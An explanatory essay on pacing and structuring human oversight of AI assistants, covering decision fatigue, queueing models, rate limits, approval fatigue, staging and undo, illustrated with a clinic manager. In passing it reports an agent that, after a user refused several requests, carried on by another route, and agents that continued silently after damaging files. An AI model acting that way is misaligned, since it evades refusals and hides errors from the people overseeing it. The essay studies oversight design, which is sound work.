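These figures are self-reported and correlational. People in demanding jobs may oversee more AI and also be more tired for other reasons. The survey question defined the fatigue as caused by AI, so anyone who answered yes was also blaming AI, even if they had felt the fatigue only once. BCG, the consultancy that led the survey, also sells companies advice on reorganising work. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, BCG's own summary, is more careful than the headlines. It says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion, and adds that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks.

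Records of what people did are better evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the program. Output per developer doubled within ten months. The total volume of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

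The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra work by approving it quickly.

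Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Perhaps many of the old reviews had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, so they can't rule out a loss of quality. They did find evidence against a sudden collapse, which might have been expected when the load doubled.

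### Whether deciding wears people out

Designers often justify slowing the pace of decisions by citing *decision fatigue*, the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, reports that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The study covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

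Critics suggested that the result could arise without tired judges if prisoners seen soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer, or if judges aimed for sessions of a certain length. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, using newly collected data from the same setting. Neither explanation accounted for the result, and they found a "similar, though weaker" pattern. The replication is useful but not independent, because two of its four authors had worked on the original study. It also leaves open whether the cause was fatigue, hunger or bad mood.

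Other studies support this. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day. Clinicians interviewed for *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* said their decisions got worse over long shifts.

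Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, argue that most research on decision fatigue is weak because researchers could decide what counted as fatigue after seeing the data. They fixed their own tests in advance, then examined 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed care. The share of calls rated most urgent rose from 14.8% at around eight in the morning to 21.1% at around midnight. Fatigue could explain the rise, but people who call at midnight may also have different problems, and their local clinics are closed.

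For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the afternoon hours when shifts overlapped. Calls went more or less at random to nurses finishing a morning shift, who had worked for an average of 6.5 hours, or to nurses who had been working for about half an hour. If fatigue mattered, the first group should have given higher ratings or relied more on their usual rating for each type of problem, but the differences were tiny. The nurses' decisions also showed no more signs of fatigue before a break than after it. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

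This is the strongest of these tests, though it measured how the nurses' ratings shifted, not whether the ratings were right. The nurses had software to guide their questions and worked at a controlled pace, taking one call at a time with an average of almost five minutes between calls. The study suggests that people can decide steadily for most of a working day when decisions come one at a time, but it can't show how they would cope with several at once.

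A designer shouldn't assume that the clinic manager can make only a limited number of good decisions each day. A better reason to limit the pace of decisions applies even to someone who never gets tired.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose the manager can properly decide 12 matters an hour, or one every five minutes on average. Even if only 8 arrive an hour, she can fall behind at times, because they arrive unevenly, some take longer than others, and she can't save time from quiet periods for busy ones.

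Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard model of such a queue. If *m* is the average time a decision takes and *ρ* is the share of her time that decisions take up, the average wait before she starts on a new matter is

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *m*

Here *c*² is the variance of decision times divided by the square of their average, which measures how much they vary. Adding *m* to the wait gives the average time to completion.

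The table compares three cases with the same five-minute average. In the first, every decision takes exactly five minutes. In the second, many decisions are short and a few are long, following an exponential distribution, so *c*² is 1. In the third, nine decisions in ten take two minutes and the other takes 32.

| Arrivals per hour | Always 5 minutes | Exponential times | Mostly 2 minutes, sometimes 32 |
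|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 10 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 11 | 33 minutes | 60 minutes | 122 minutes |
| 12 or more | No stable average | No stable average | No stable average |

With exponentially distributed times, going from 8 arrivals an hour to 11 raises the load by three-eighths but quadruples the average time to completion. At 12, she could keep up only if arrivals and decision times never varied. Above 12, the backlog grows no matter how regular they are. At 14, for example, she would end an eight-hour day with about 16 matters undecided.

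These figures assume that matters arrive as a Poisson process, meaning independently of one another and at a constant average rate. They also assume that she handles one matter at a time, has no other work, and never drops anything from the queue. The averages are long-run averages. At 11 an hour, the queue takes several working days to settle, so if she clears it every evening, her waits will be shorter than those in the table. An assistant that asks five follow-up questions at once breaks the independence assumption, and such clusters make waits longer.

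Variation in decision time matters because one long decision holds up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo use this to show that AI can reduce the average time spent on each task and still delay its completion. Suppose eight tasks arrive an hour and each takes the manager exactly five minutes without AI. With AI, she needs only two minutes to check a draft, but one draft in 20 contains an error that later takes her 40 minutes to repair. Her average falls to four minutes a task, but the average time to completion, including waiting, rises from 10 minutes to 17.

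A person can keep up with 14 matters an hour only by spending less than 4.3 minutes on each. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is a rational response to a long queue, since every minute spent checking one draft delays all the others. The best policy in the model is for a busy reviewer to let more of the low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unchecked. At He and colleagues' company, people also reviewed a smaller share of the changes as the volume grew, though the company had also chosen to send more of them to automated reviewers. A manager who approves things faster and faster may therefore be doing the best she can with a queue that somebody else should have shortened, rather than being lazy or exhausted.

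### A rate limit in numbers

A common rate limit is the *token bucket*. The assistant spends a token each time it shows the manager a decision. The bucket gains tokens at a steady rate until it is full, and when it is empty, new decisions wait. This allows short bursts of decisions but prevents long ones.

Suppose the bucket holds 4 tokens and gains 8 an hour, or one every seven and a half minutes. In any one hour she can then receive at most 4 + 8 = 12 decisions, which is what she can handle, and over a whole day the average can't stay much above 8 an hour. At nine o'clock the bucket is full, and the assistant has ten questions about the new reminders. If each takes her five minutes, the morning goes like this:

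| Question | Reaches her at | She finishes it at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 9:00 | 9:05, 9:10, 9:15 and 9:20 |
| 5 | 9:07:30 | 9:25 |
| 6 | 9:15 | 9:30 |
| 7 | 9:22:30 | 9:35 |
| 8 | 9:30 | 9:40 |
| 9 | 9:37:30 | 9:45 |
| 10 | 9:45 | 9:50 |

She finishes at 9:50, as she would have if all ten questions had arrived at nine, but she never has more than four in front of her. The limit saves her work only if the assistant uses the delay to remove questions she no longer needs to answer. Her answer to question 3 may settle question 8 while it is still waiting. If she decides that only patients under 70 will get text messages, for example, the assistant can delete its question about large print for older patients.

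A limit can also hide a growing backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that must review AI output, notes that a cap on admitted work protects the reviewer but doesn't guarantee a short queue. Under Little's law, the average wait equals the average backlog divided by the rate at which work gets done. If the assistant produces 11 questions an hour and the bucket releases 8, the backlog grows by 3 an hour. After eight hours, 24 questions are waiting, and the last will take three hours to reach her.

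So the assistant has to slow down too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system must delay work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The limit should count minutes as well as items, since ten questions about staffing usually take longer to answer than ten about wording. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that if a system admits work by its estimated length and all of it must be finished within the period, the cap needs a safety margin in case the estimates are too low.

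Often the easiest remedy is to have the assistant ask fewer follow-up questions. Suppose the manager makes four requests an hour, and each decision leads to half of another on average. Those requests eventually produce 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 decisions an hour, and each takes 15 minutes to complete on average, as in the table. If each decision leads to two-thirds of another, the total is 4 / (1 − 2/3) = 12, and she can no longer keep up. She might not realise why, because the assistant would seem to ask only slightly more questions than before.

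### Batches and parallel agents

The simplest alternative to sending questions as they arise is a *batch*, in which the assistant saves its questions and presents them together at a set time. The manager can then work on other things without interruption and answer related questions consistently. If she needs two minutes to find her place again after each interruption, she loses 16 minutes to eight scattered questions but only two to one batch of eight. Rogelberg reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley recommend confining AI work to a set part of the day, based on eight months of observing a technology firm rather than on a trial.

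If questions arrive evenly and she sees them in batches every two hours, each waits an hour on average before she looks at it. At 8 arrivals an hour, a two-hour batch holds 16 questions on average, or 80 minutes of work. Under the random-arrival assumption, about one batch in 45 will hold more than 24, which is more than she can finish before the next batch comes. A single batch at the end of the day would hold 64 questions and take over five hours, so she would almost certainly rush it. A batch therefore needs a maximum size as well as a scheduled time.

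Large batches also tempt people to accept everything at once. An "accept all" button makes this easier, but removing the button may not help. In a classroom experiment by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, students received eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing. Some could accept the whole set with one choice, and 32% did. Others had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 31% of them accepted all eight anyway. (A software fault stopped students in the first group from picking several suggestions individually, but it didn't affect their initial choice to accept all, some or none.)

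The load also depends on how many AI agents a person supervises at once. In the BCG survey, people reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and lower productivity with four or more. This doesn't show that three agents is a safe number, because a tool may need very little supervision and people weren't assigned their tools at random. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the researchers' broader conclusion that agents can't "be stacked indefinitely on a single user".

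A queue model gives a better idea of where to stop. Suppose each agent works for 15 minutes on average, asks the manager a question, and waits for her answer before it continues. She still needs five minutes per question on average, and both times follow exponential distributions. The standard formula for this kind of queue gives these results:

| Agents | Questions she answers per hour | Average time an agent waits for its answer | Share of her time taken up |
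|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5 minutes | 25% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 8 minutes | 65% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 17 minutes | 95% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 35 minutes | Almost 100% |

Going from three agents to six increases the work done by nearly half, but leaves her with almost no time between questions. Going from six to ten adds about half a question an hour. The backlog can't grow without limit here, because an agent that is waiting can't ask another question. If the agents keep working while they wait and ask at the same rate, three of them produce 12 questions an hour, which is enough to overwhelm her. A cap on the number of agents is therefore much safer when each agent is also limited to one unanswered question.

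### Enforced pauses

The evidence is weak for locking the screen for ten minutes every hour, as a designer might do if fatigue were the main problem. Parole judges ruled more favourably again after a break, and Meier and colleagues suggest that mandatory breaks could help. But among the Swedish nurses, breaks of 8 to 40 minutes made no clear difference to decisions.

Pauses also reduce the manager's capacity. If she works only 50 minutes of every hour, she can decide 10 matters an hour instead of 12. With 8 matters arriving each hour, the average time to complete one rises from 15 minutes to about 30. The pause may still be worth having for her comfort, but the assistant should stop producing questions while she rests so that she doesn't return to a longer queue and have a reason to hurry.

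Sharing the work may do more good than pausing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI for long periods wears down the attention and skill it requires, partly because people stop looking closely at approval requests. They recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. Rotation lets one person rest while another handles the queue, though the clinic would need a second person who knows enough to decide.

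A much shorter pause can come before a single decision. Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing functions* for techniques such as delaying the AI's suggestion or withholding it until the person asks. Tao and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which these techniques made people more critical of AI suggestions. These techniques address a different problem from a rate limit because they slow the person rather than the assistant.

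### Asking for a reason

Tao and colleagues tested whether people choose more carefully when they have to explain themselves. Students in a university data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions tailored to the draft. Four were sound, and each of the other four had a deliberate flaw: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, or a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

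The main comparison involved 129 students, assigned at random. Half only had to accept or reject each suggestion. The others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Accept or reject only | Accept or reject with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who wrote reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions. That small difference could easily be chance, but if they had simply become suspicious of the AI, they would have accepted fewer sound suggestions too. On average, they handled about 5.8 of the eight suggestions correctly, compared with 4.6 for the other students.

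Many of the reasons were poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one with the same comment, "Not really necessary". Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. More often, students rejected it because it didn't fit their argument, which wouldn't have protected them if it had fit. Requiring a reason can't supply knowledge that a person lacks, and Tao and colleagues suspect that it mostly helps people who already know the subject.

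The experiment also can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of spending longer on the decision. The request for a reason may have hinted that something was wrong. Half the suggestions were flawed, a much higher share than a student would normally see.

Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant's proposals are flawed. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them, or 22 seconds more per decision. If half of the proposals are flawed and the benefit is the same as in the experiment, requiring reasons prevents about one bad acceptance in every eight decisions and adds three minutes. If only one proposal in twenty is flawed, preventing one bad acceptance takes about 83 decisions and an extra half hour. The manager should then write reasons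 only where a mistake would take more than half an hour to fix. That probably includes changes to the nurses' shifts, but not the greeting in a text message.

The same 22 seconds matter much more when she is already busy. They reduce her capacity from 12 decisions an hour to about 11.2. At 8 arrivals an hour, the average time to completion rises from 15 minutes to 19. At 11 an hour, the long-run average rises from one hour to more than five. In practice she would write "fine" in every box before letting that happen, and the requirement would still take some of her time but give the clinic little of the benefit. So a designer should reduce the number of decisions before making each one slower.

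### Urgent matters

Limiting when the assistant can ask questions will sometimes delay an urgent one. Suppose the assistant presents its questions at 11:30 and 16:00, and at 11:40 it notices that the reminders due to go out at noon give the wrong address. If it waits until 16:00 to raise the problem, patients will go to the wrong building.

Handling urgent matters first delays the others only slightly, as long as few are urgent. In the queue with 11 arrivals an hour and exponential decision times, suppose one of the 11 is urgent and she takes it up as soon as she finishes her current decision. By the usual formula for a queue with priorities, urgent matters take an average of 10 minutes from arrival to completion and the rest take 65, compared with 60 for everything when nothing has priority. If the assistant marks half of them urgent, the urgent ones take about 13 minutes and the others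 about 107. An assistant that seeks quick answers to everything, or a supplier who benefits from them, can therefore defeat the arrangement by marking too many matters urgent.

A deadline is harder to abuse than a label. The assistant could be allowed to interrupt only if an answer at the next batch would come too late, and it would have to state the deadline and what happens then, such as "messages go out at noon". A strict limit on interruptions would be dangerous because it might block a real emergency. It is safer to let every such interruption through, count them, and have someone look into the cause if there are more than a couple a day.

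The clinic could start with two batches a day of no more than five questions each. At five minutes a question, they would take up to 50 minutes of the manager's day. Questions that didn't fit would move to the next batch, after the assistant had merged duplicates and deleted any that her earlier answers had settled. If the backlog grew for several days in a row, the assistant would have to ask fewer follow-up questions or stop some of its work. The manager would write a reason only for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

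To find out whether this pace suits her, the clinic needs to check how carefully she reviews items as well as how long the queue is, because she can always shorten the queue by approving things without reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the AI and how many planted errors they catch. The clinic could plant one harmless error a week, such as a draft reminder with an impossible date, and block the message whatever she decides. If she starts to miss errors she used to catch, the clinic should send her fewer questions, even if she always finishes on time.

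## Using reversible defaults instead of constant approval

Once the manager has chosen text-message reminders, the assistant might need to take 50 small steps a day to carry out the plan, such as moving appointments, correcting phone numbers and drafting messages. Before each step, many assistants send an *approval request*, a prompt asking the person to permit the action. At a minute each, these requests would take the manager 50 minutes a day, as long as both of her daily batches of questions together. A rate limit would spread the requests out, but she would still have to answer all of them.

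An assistant could act first whenever the user can easily undo the result, show the user what changed, and ask for approval only before steps that are hard or impossible to undo.

### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later measured the problem in Claude Code, its assistant that writes and runs software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

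Anthropic was arguing for that automated check, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, since they were the same throughout. Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands, which is weak evidence by itself because most commands are harmless. However, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem readier to push back on a whole plan than on one step of it.

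Reviewers were more careful in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required, which is another drawback of asking for approval.

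Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of such actions overall. Some of these participants joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, designers shouldn't expect a settings page to solve the problem if people can choose "ask" for every kind of action.

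Professionals describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse.

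Respondents did adjust their attention to the risk. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% were less willing to permit deletion than other actions. Salerno and colleagues conclude that requests should state whether an action can be undone, and how. Refusing a step, however, does not make clear to an agent that the goal itself is off limits. The study describes an interviewee who turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route.

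*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents mishandling files. The reports include confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet done harm. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine whatever the file contains.

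A collection of failure reports can't show how often approval works, because nobody files a report when an approval request stops a mistake. But the 80 cases do show that some people accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of requests in a session.

### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning how much damage a mistake would do. The system first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends only the remainder to a person. At the clinic, the sorting might look like this:

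| Action | What undoing it takes | Damage if wrong | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read last month's appointments | Nothing | Little, while the data stays in the clinic | Goes ahead |
| Correct the layout of a draft notice | Restoring the old draft | Little | Goes ahead and lists the change |
| Delete old appointment templates | Taking them out of a 30-day bin | Moderate | Moves them to the bin and lists them |
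| Change next month's timetable | Restoring it, if nobody has acted on it yet | Moderate | Prepares it for her to publish |
| Text 400 patients | Impossible, though a correction may help | High | Asks first |
| Send patient records to an outside company | Impossible | Very high | Never does it |

The third row shows that reversibility is partly a design decision. Deletion is permanent or harmless depending on whether there is a bin.

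*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The timetable meets all three until she publishes it. After that, restoring the file doesn't help a patient who has already taken the morning off work.

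Researchers sorted 536 tools that AI agents can call, such as functions for editing a file or sending a message, into five classes. About 62% only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 31 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the most serious class, which includes disclosing information to outsiders. Agents seem to use the harmless tools far more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. An AI model made those judgements without seeing what happened afterwards, so the figure is rough. If it is approximately right, asking for approval only before irreversible actions would remove most requests.

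But the sorting is harder than it looks in the table. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's proposals, and agreed with the original class in only 75 cases. He put 67 tools in a more serious class and six in a less serious one. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which often depends on the workplace rather than the tool.

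Sorting alone may not save attention either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent sessions that involved no attack. A crude rule of asking before every write action would have produced 1,895 requests, and their system, which also watched for data leaving the session, would have produced 1,904. Asking only about severe actions would have cut the number to 1,087, but in a set of 29 attacks it would have stopped the harmful action in 9, while their system would have stopped it in all 29. Saving copies so that more actions counted as reversible removed just one request from the ordinary sessions, because so few actions qualified. A designer who wants fewer requests therefore usually has to make more actions reversible, not just label the ones that already are.

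### Undo, staging and delay

The simplest way to undo an assistant's work is to keep a list of its completed actions and reverse them, latest first. *POLAR* (2026) describes earlier systems that work like this. Suppose the assistant moves one patient from 9:00 to 10:00 and then puts another at 9:00. If it undid the first change before the second, both patients would be booked for 9:00.

Some actions have no exact reverse, so the software needs a *compensating action*, such as a refund for a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) records every tool call and looks up its compensating action when something goes wrong. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having had no effects to undo. This is dangerous for a text message, which has no compensating action because nobody can unsend it. Waghmare and Sufi's system instead puts any action it doesn't recognise in the most serious class.

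A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the earlier state. It means the designer doesn't have to work out how to reverse each action, but restoring it can destroy other people's work. If the assistant changes the timetable at nine and a nurse adds her holiday at ten, going back to the nine o'clock copy deletes the holiday. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring the whole copy erased the later work. Restoring it only if nobody else had changed the file protected that work but left the mistake in place. Merging the two versions reversed the agent's edit and kept the other person's if they were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the program left the decision to a person.

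*Staging* avoids much of this by keeping changes out of the real files until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does it in these steps:

1. When the agent changes a file, the system writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone.
2. A table records where each file's current version is, or that the agent has deleted it. The agent sees its own changes as if they were real.
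3. After each command, the system adds a marker to its log and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent spots a mistake, it can return to any earlier marker.
4. At the end, the user sees the net result: files added, changed, renamed or deleted.
5. The user commits the changes to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do either.

Once an agent has read a password, staging can't undo that, so the system requires the user's approval before the agent reads anything sensitive. If the user doesn't answer in time, the system denies access.

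The researchers tested the new file system on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Claude Code with the new file system noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, but the changes were still pending the user's review. Without the file system, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask in the eleventh. On 112 routine tasks, it needed the user 0.4 times per task with the file system and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was about the same.

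This is good evidence that staging prevents immediate damage with fewer interruptions. It is weaker evidence about the final review, because no users took part. A person facing a long list of changes might accept them all, like the students who accepted all eight of their AI suggestions. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so their lists of changes were short. The clinic's list should therefore start with anything unusual, such as "3 appointments deleted", and keep the 40 corrected phone numbers on one line.

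For actions that nobody can reverse, the remaining option is *delayed execution*. The assistant queues the action with a release time, and anyone authorized can cancel it before then. Email programs offer "undo send" by waiting a few seconds before sending. The clinic's assistant could queue the noon reminders at ten, show the manager one sample and the number of recipients, and check again at noon that each appointment still exists.

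The designer must decide what happens to a pending action if nobody reviews it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how a deferred action can expire and cause the system to reverse the earlier steps. For routine reminders, sending by default makes more sense because patients expect them. A message to a new group of patients should expire unsent.

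### What a minute of asking buys

Suppose that 2% of the assistant's actions are unwanted. Asking takes the manager a minute each time and catches 70% of the unwanted ones. If the assistant acts first instead, she notices 90% of the unwanted actions and undoes each in five minutes. Each of the rest costs her an hour. Acting first then costs an average of

0.02 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60) = 0.21 minutes per action

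Asking costs the minute itself plus an hour for each unwanted action that she approves by mistake:

1 + 0.02 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.36 minutes per action

For 50 actions a day, acting first would take about 10 minutes and asking would take 68. The figure for asking assumes that she never rechecks what she has approved. If she noticed and undid errors in approved actions as readily as other errors, asking would take 1.06 minutes per action, still five times as long as acting first. Even if she never noticed any errors, acting first would take only 1.2 minutes per action, because no error here does more than an hour's damage.

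If nobody can undo the action and an error takes up 6,000 minutes (100 hours) of staff time, acting first takes an average of 0.02 × 6,000 = 120 minutes per action. Asking takes an average of 1 + 0.02 × 0.3 × 6,000 = 37 minutes, so the assistant should ask her first.

If an error does the same damage whether or not she approved it, there is a simple rule. Let *a* be the minutes that asking takes, *p* the share of actions that are unwanted, *c* the share of those she catches, and *L* the average loss from an error that goes through. Asking is worthwhile when

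*p* × *c* × *L* > *a*

With the figures above, *L* has to exceed 1 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about 71 minutes. For a new assistant that gets 10% of its actions wrong, the threshold is 14 minutes, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask more often in the first weeks than later.

The least certain of these numbers is *c*. If the manager caught only 13.6% of unwanted actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would rise to about six hours. For the irreversible action, the expected loss with asking would be 105 minutes, only slightly less than the 120 without asking. So unnecessary requests take up the manager's time and, if they wear down her attention, also remove most of the protection that the few important requests provide.

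Two other ways of handling the irreversible action compare well with relying on a tired reviewer. If the assistant delays the action for an hour without asking for approval, and someone notices half the errors in time and cancels them in five minutes, the average time lost is about 60 minutes. An automated check that caught 89% of errors would reduce that to about 13 minutes, plus any time lost when it blocked good actions. But Anthropic's test used obviously dangerous commands. A reminder with the wrong address looks like any other, and a check without the clinic's new address would let it through.

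The one-minute figure is also open to question, since Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request. At that speed, and with their catch rate of about 60%, asking her about reversible actions would take 0.22 minutes, about the same as acting first, if she noticed and undid the errors she had approved as readily as other errors. But the participants had no other work to interrupt, and the descriptions they read were in plain language. The case for acting first is strongest for busy people, who are also the most likely to approve requests without reading them.

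### Defaults tend to stick

When the assistant acts first, its change becomes the default and stays unless the manager reverses it. People often leave defaults alone. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68 in favour of the default. The effect varied widely between studies. It was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

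The true average may be smaller than 0.68, since journals prefer positive results. A later meta-analysis of nudges of all kinds, by Mertens and colleagues (2022), found an average of 0.43, which fell to 0.04 when Maier and colleagues (2022) adjusted the same data for missing negative results. The adjusted figure is a reason not to rely on 0.68, but it doesn't show that defaults do nothing, because it covers everything from reminders to labels, and defaults are among the better-supported nudges.

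Even a modest effect matters, because the calculation depends on her undoing every error she notices. She may notice that the assistant has moved a nurse's break and leave the change, even though she mildly dislikes it and would have said no if asked. Whoever sets the defaults can therefore steer the clinic, much like someone who leaves plans off a shortlist. Each change should have a one-click undo beside its description, and the assistant shouldn't treat her silence as approval when it learns her preferences.

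Being able to reverse a choice may also make people less satisfied with it. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose one of their own prints to keep. Students who could swap it later liked their print less than those whose choice was final. People didn't foresee this, and tended to prefer having the chance to change their minds. The researchers explain the result by suggesting that people make the best of an outcome once they are stuck with it.

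In later experiments, Hafner, White and Handley (2012, *Spoilt for Choice*) again found that people were less satisfied with reversible choices, except when a distracting mental task kept them from imagining the alternatives. *Keeping One's Options Open* (Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster, 2011) reported that a reversible decision stays on people's minds and leaves them less working memory for other things. Neither study was a large preregistered replication of the photography study, so the effect is plausible but not settled.

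It probably doesn't apply to a corrected phone number, which the manager never chose and won't think about again. It could apply to her choice of reminders over a nurse at the door. If the assistant keeps offering to switch back, she may keep weighing a decision she had already made. The clinic could instead run the reminders for three months and hide the alternatives until a fixed review date. She could still reverse the plan in an emergency, but the assistant wouldn't ask her to reconsider it every morning.

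### What undo can't reach

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's working memory, which software can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which software can only partly reverse. Many designs provide rollback only for working memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and fewer still offered a way to undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

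Sent messages are the clearest example of actions that are hard to undo. A correction reaches patients as a second message, after some have read the first and changed their plans. The software may also have no confirmation that the first message was sent. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, includes cases in which an action succeeds but the confirmation is lost. In such a case, an assistant that tries again would text everyone twice. The test also includes faults that occur during an undo, which could leave only half the timetable restored. Each message therefore needs an identifying number so that the sending service can detect and drop repeats. The assistant should also check the result of an undo before reporting success.

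A step that leaks data can look harmless. Reading patient records changes nothing, and emailing a supplier may be routine, but an assistant that does both in that order may have disclosed the records. Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore tracks the session. Once an agent has read data, any tool that can send information out moves to the most serious class, unless every recipient is on an approved list. This adds some approval requests, but they concern leaks, which can't be undone.

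Other errors are reversible in principle but are discovered too late. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. People who notice nothing rarely write reports, so the real share of unnoticed errors is probably higher. Users can't rely on the agent to alert them, since in 68% of the reports that described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent, often because no backup existed. An undo period should therefore last longer than it usually takes to discover the error. For example, a wrong phone number may go unnoticed until the patient's next appointment, six months away, so a 30-day history of phone number changes would be too short.

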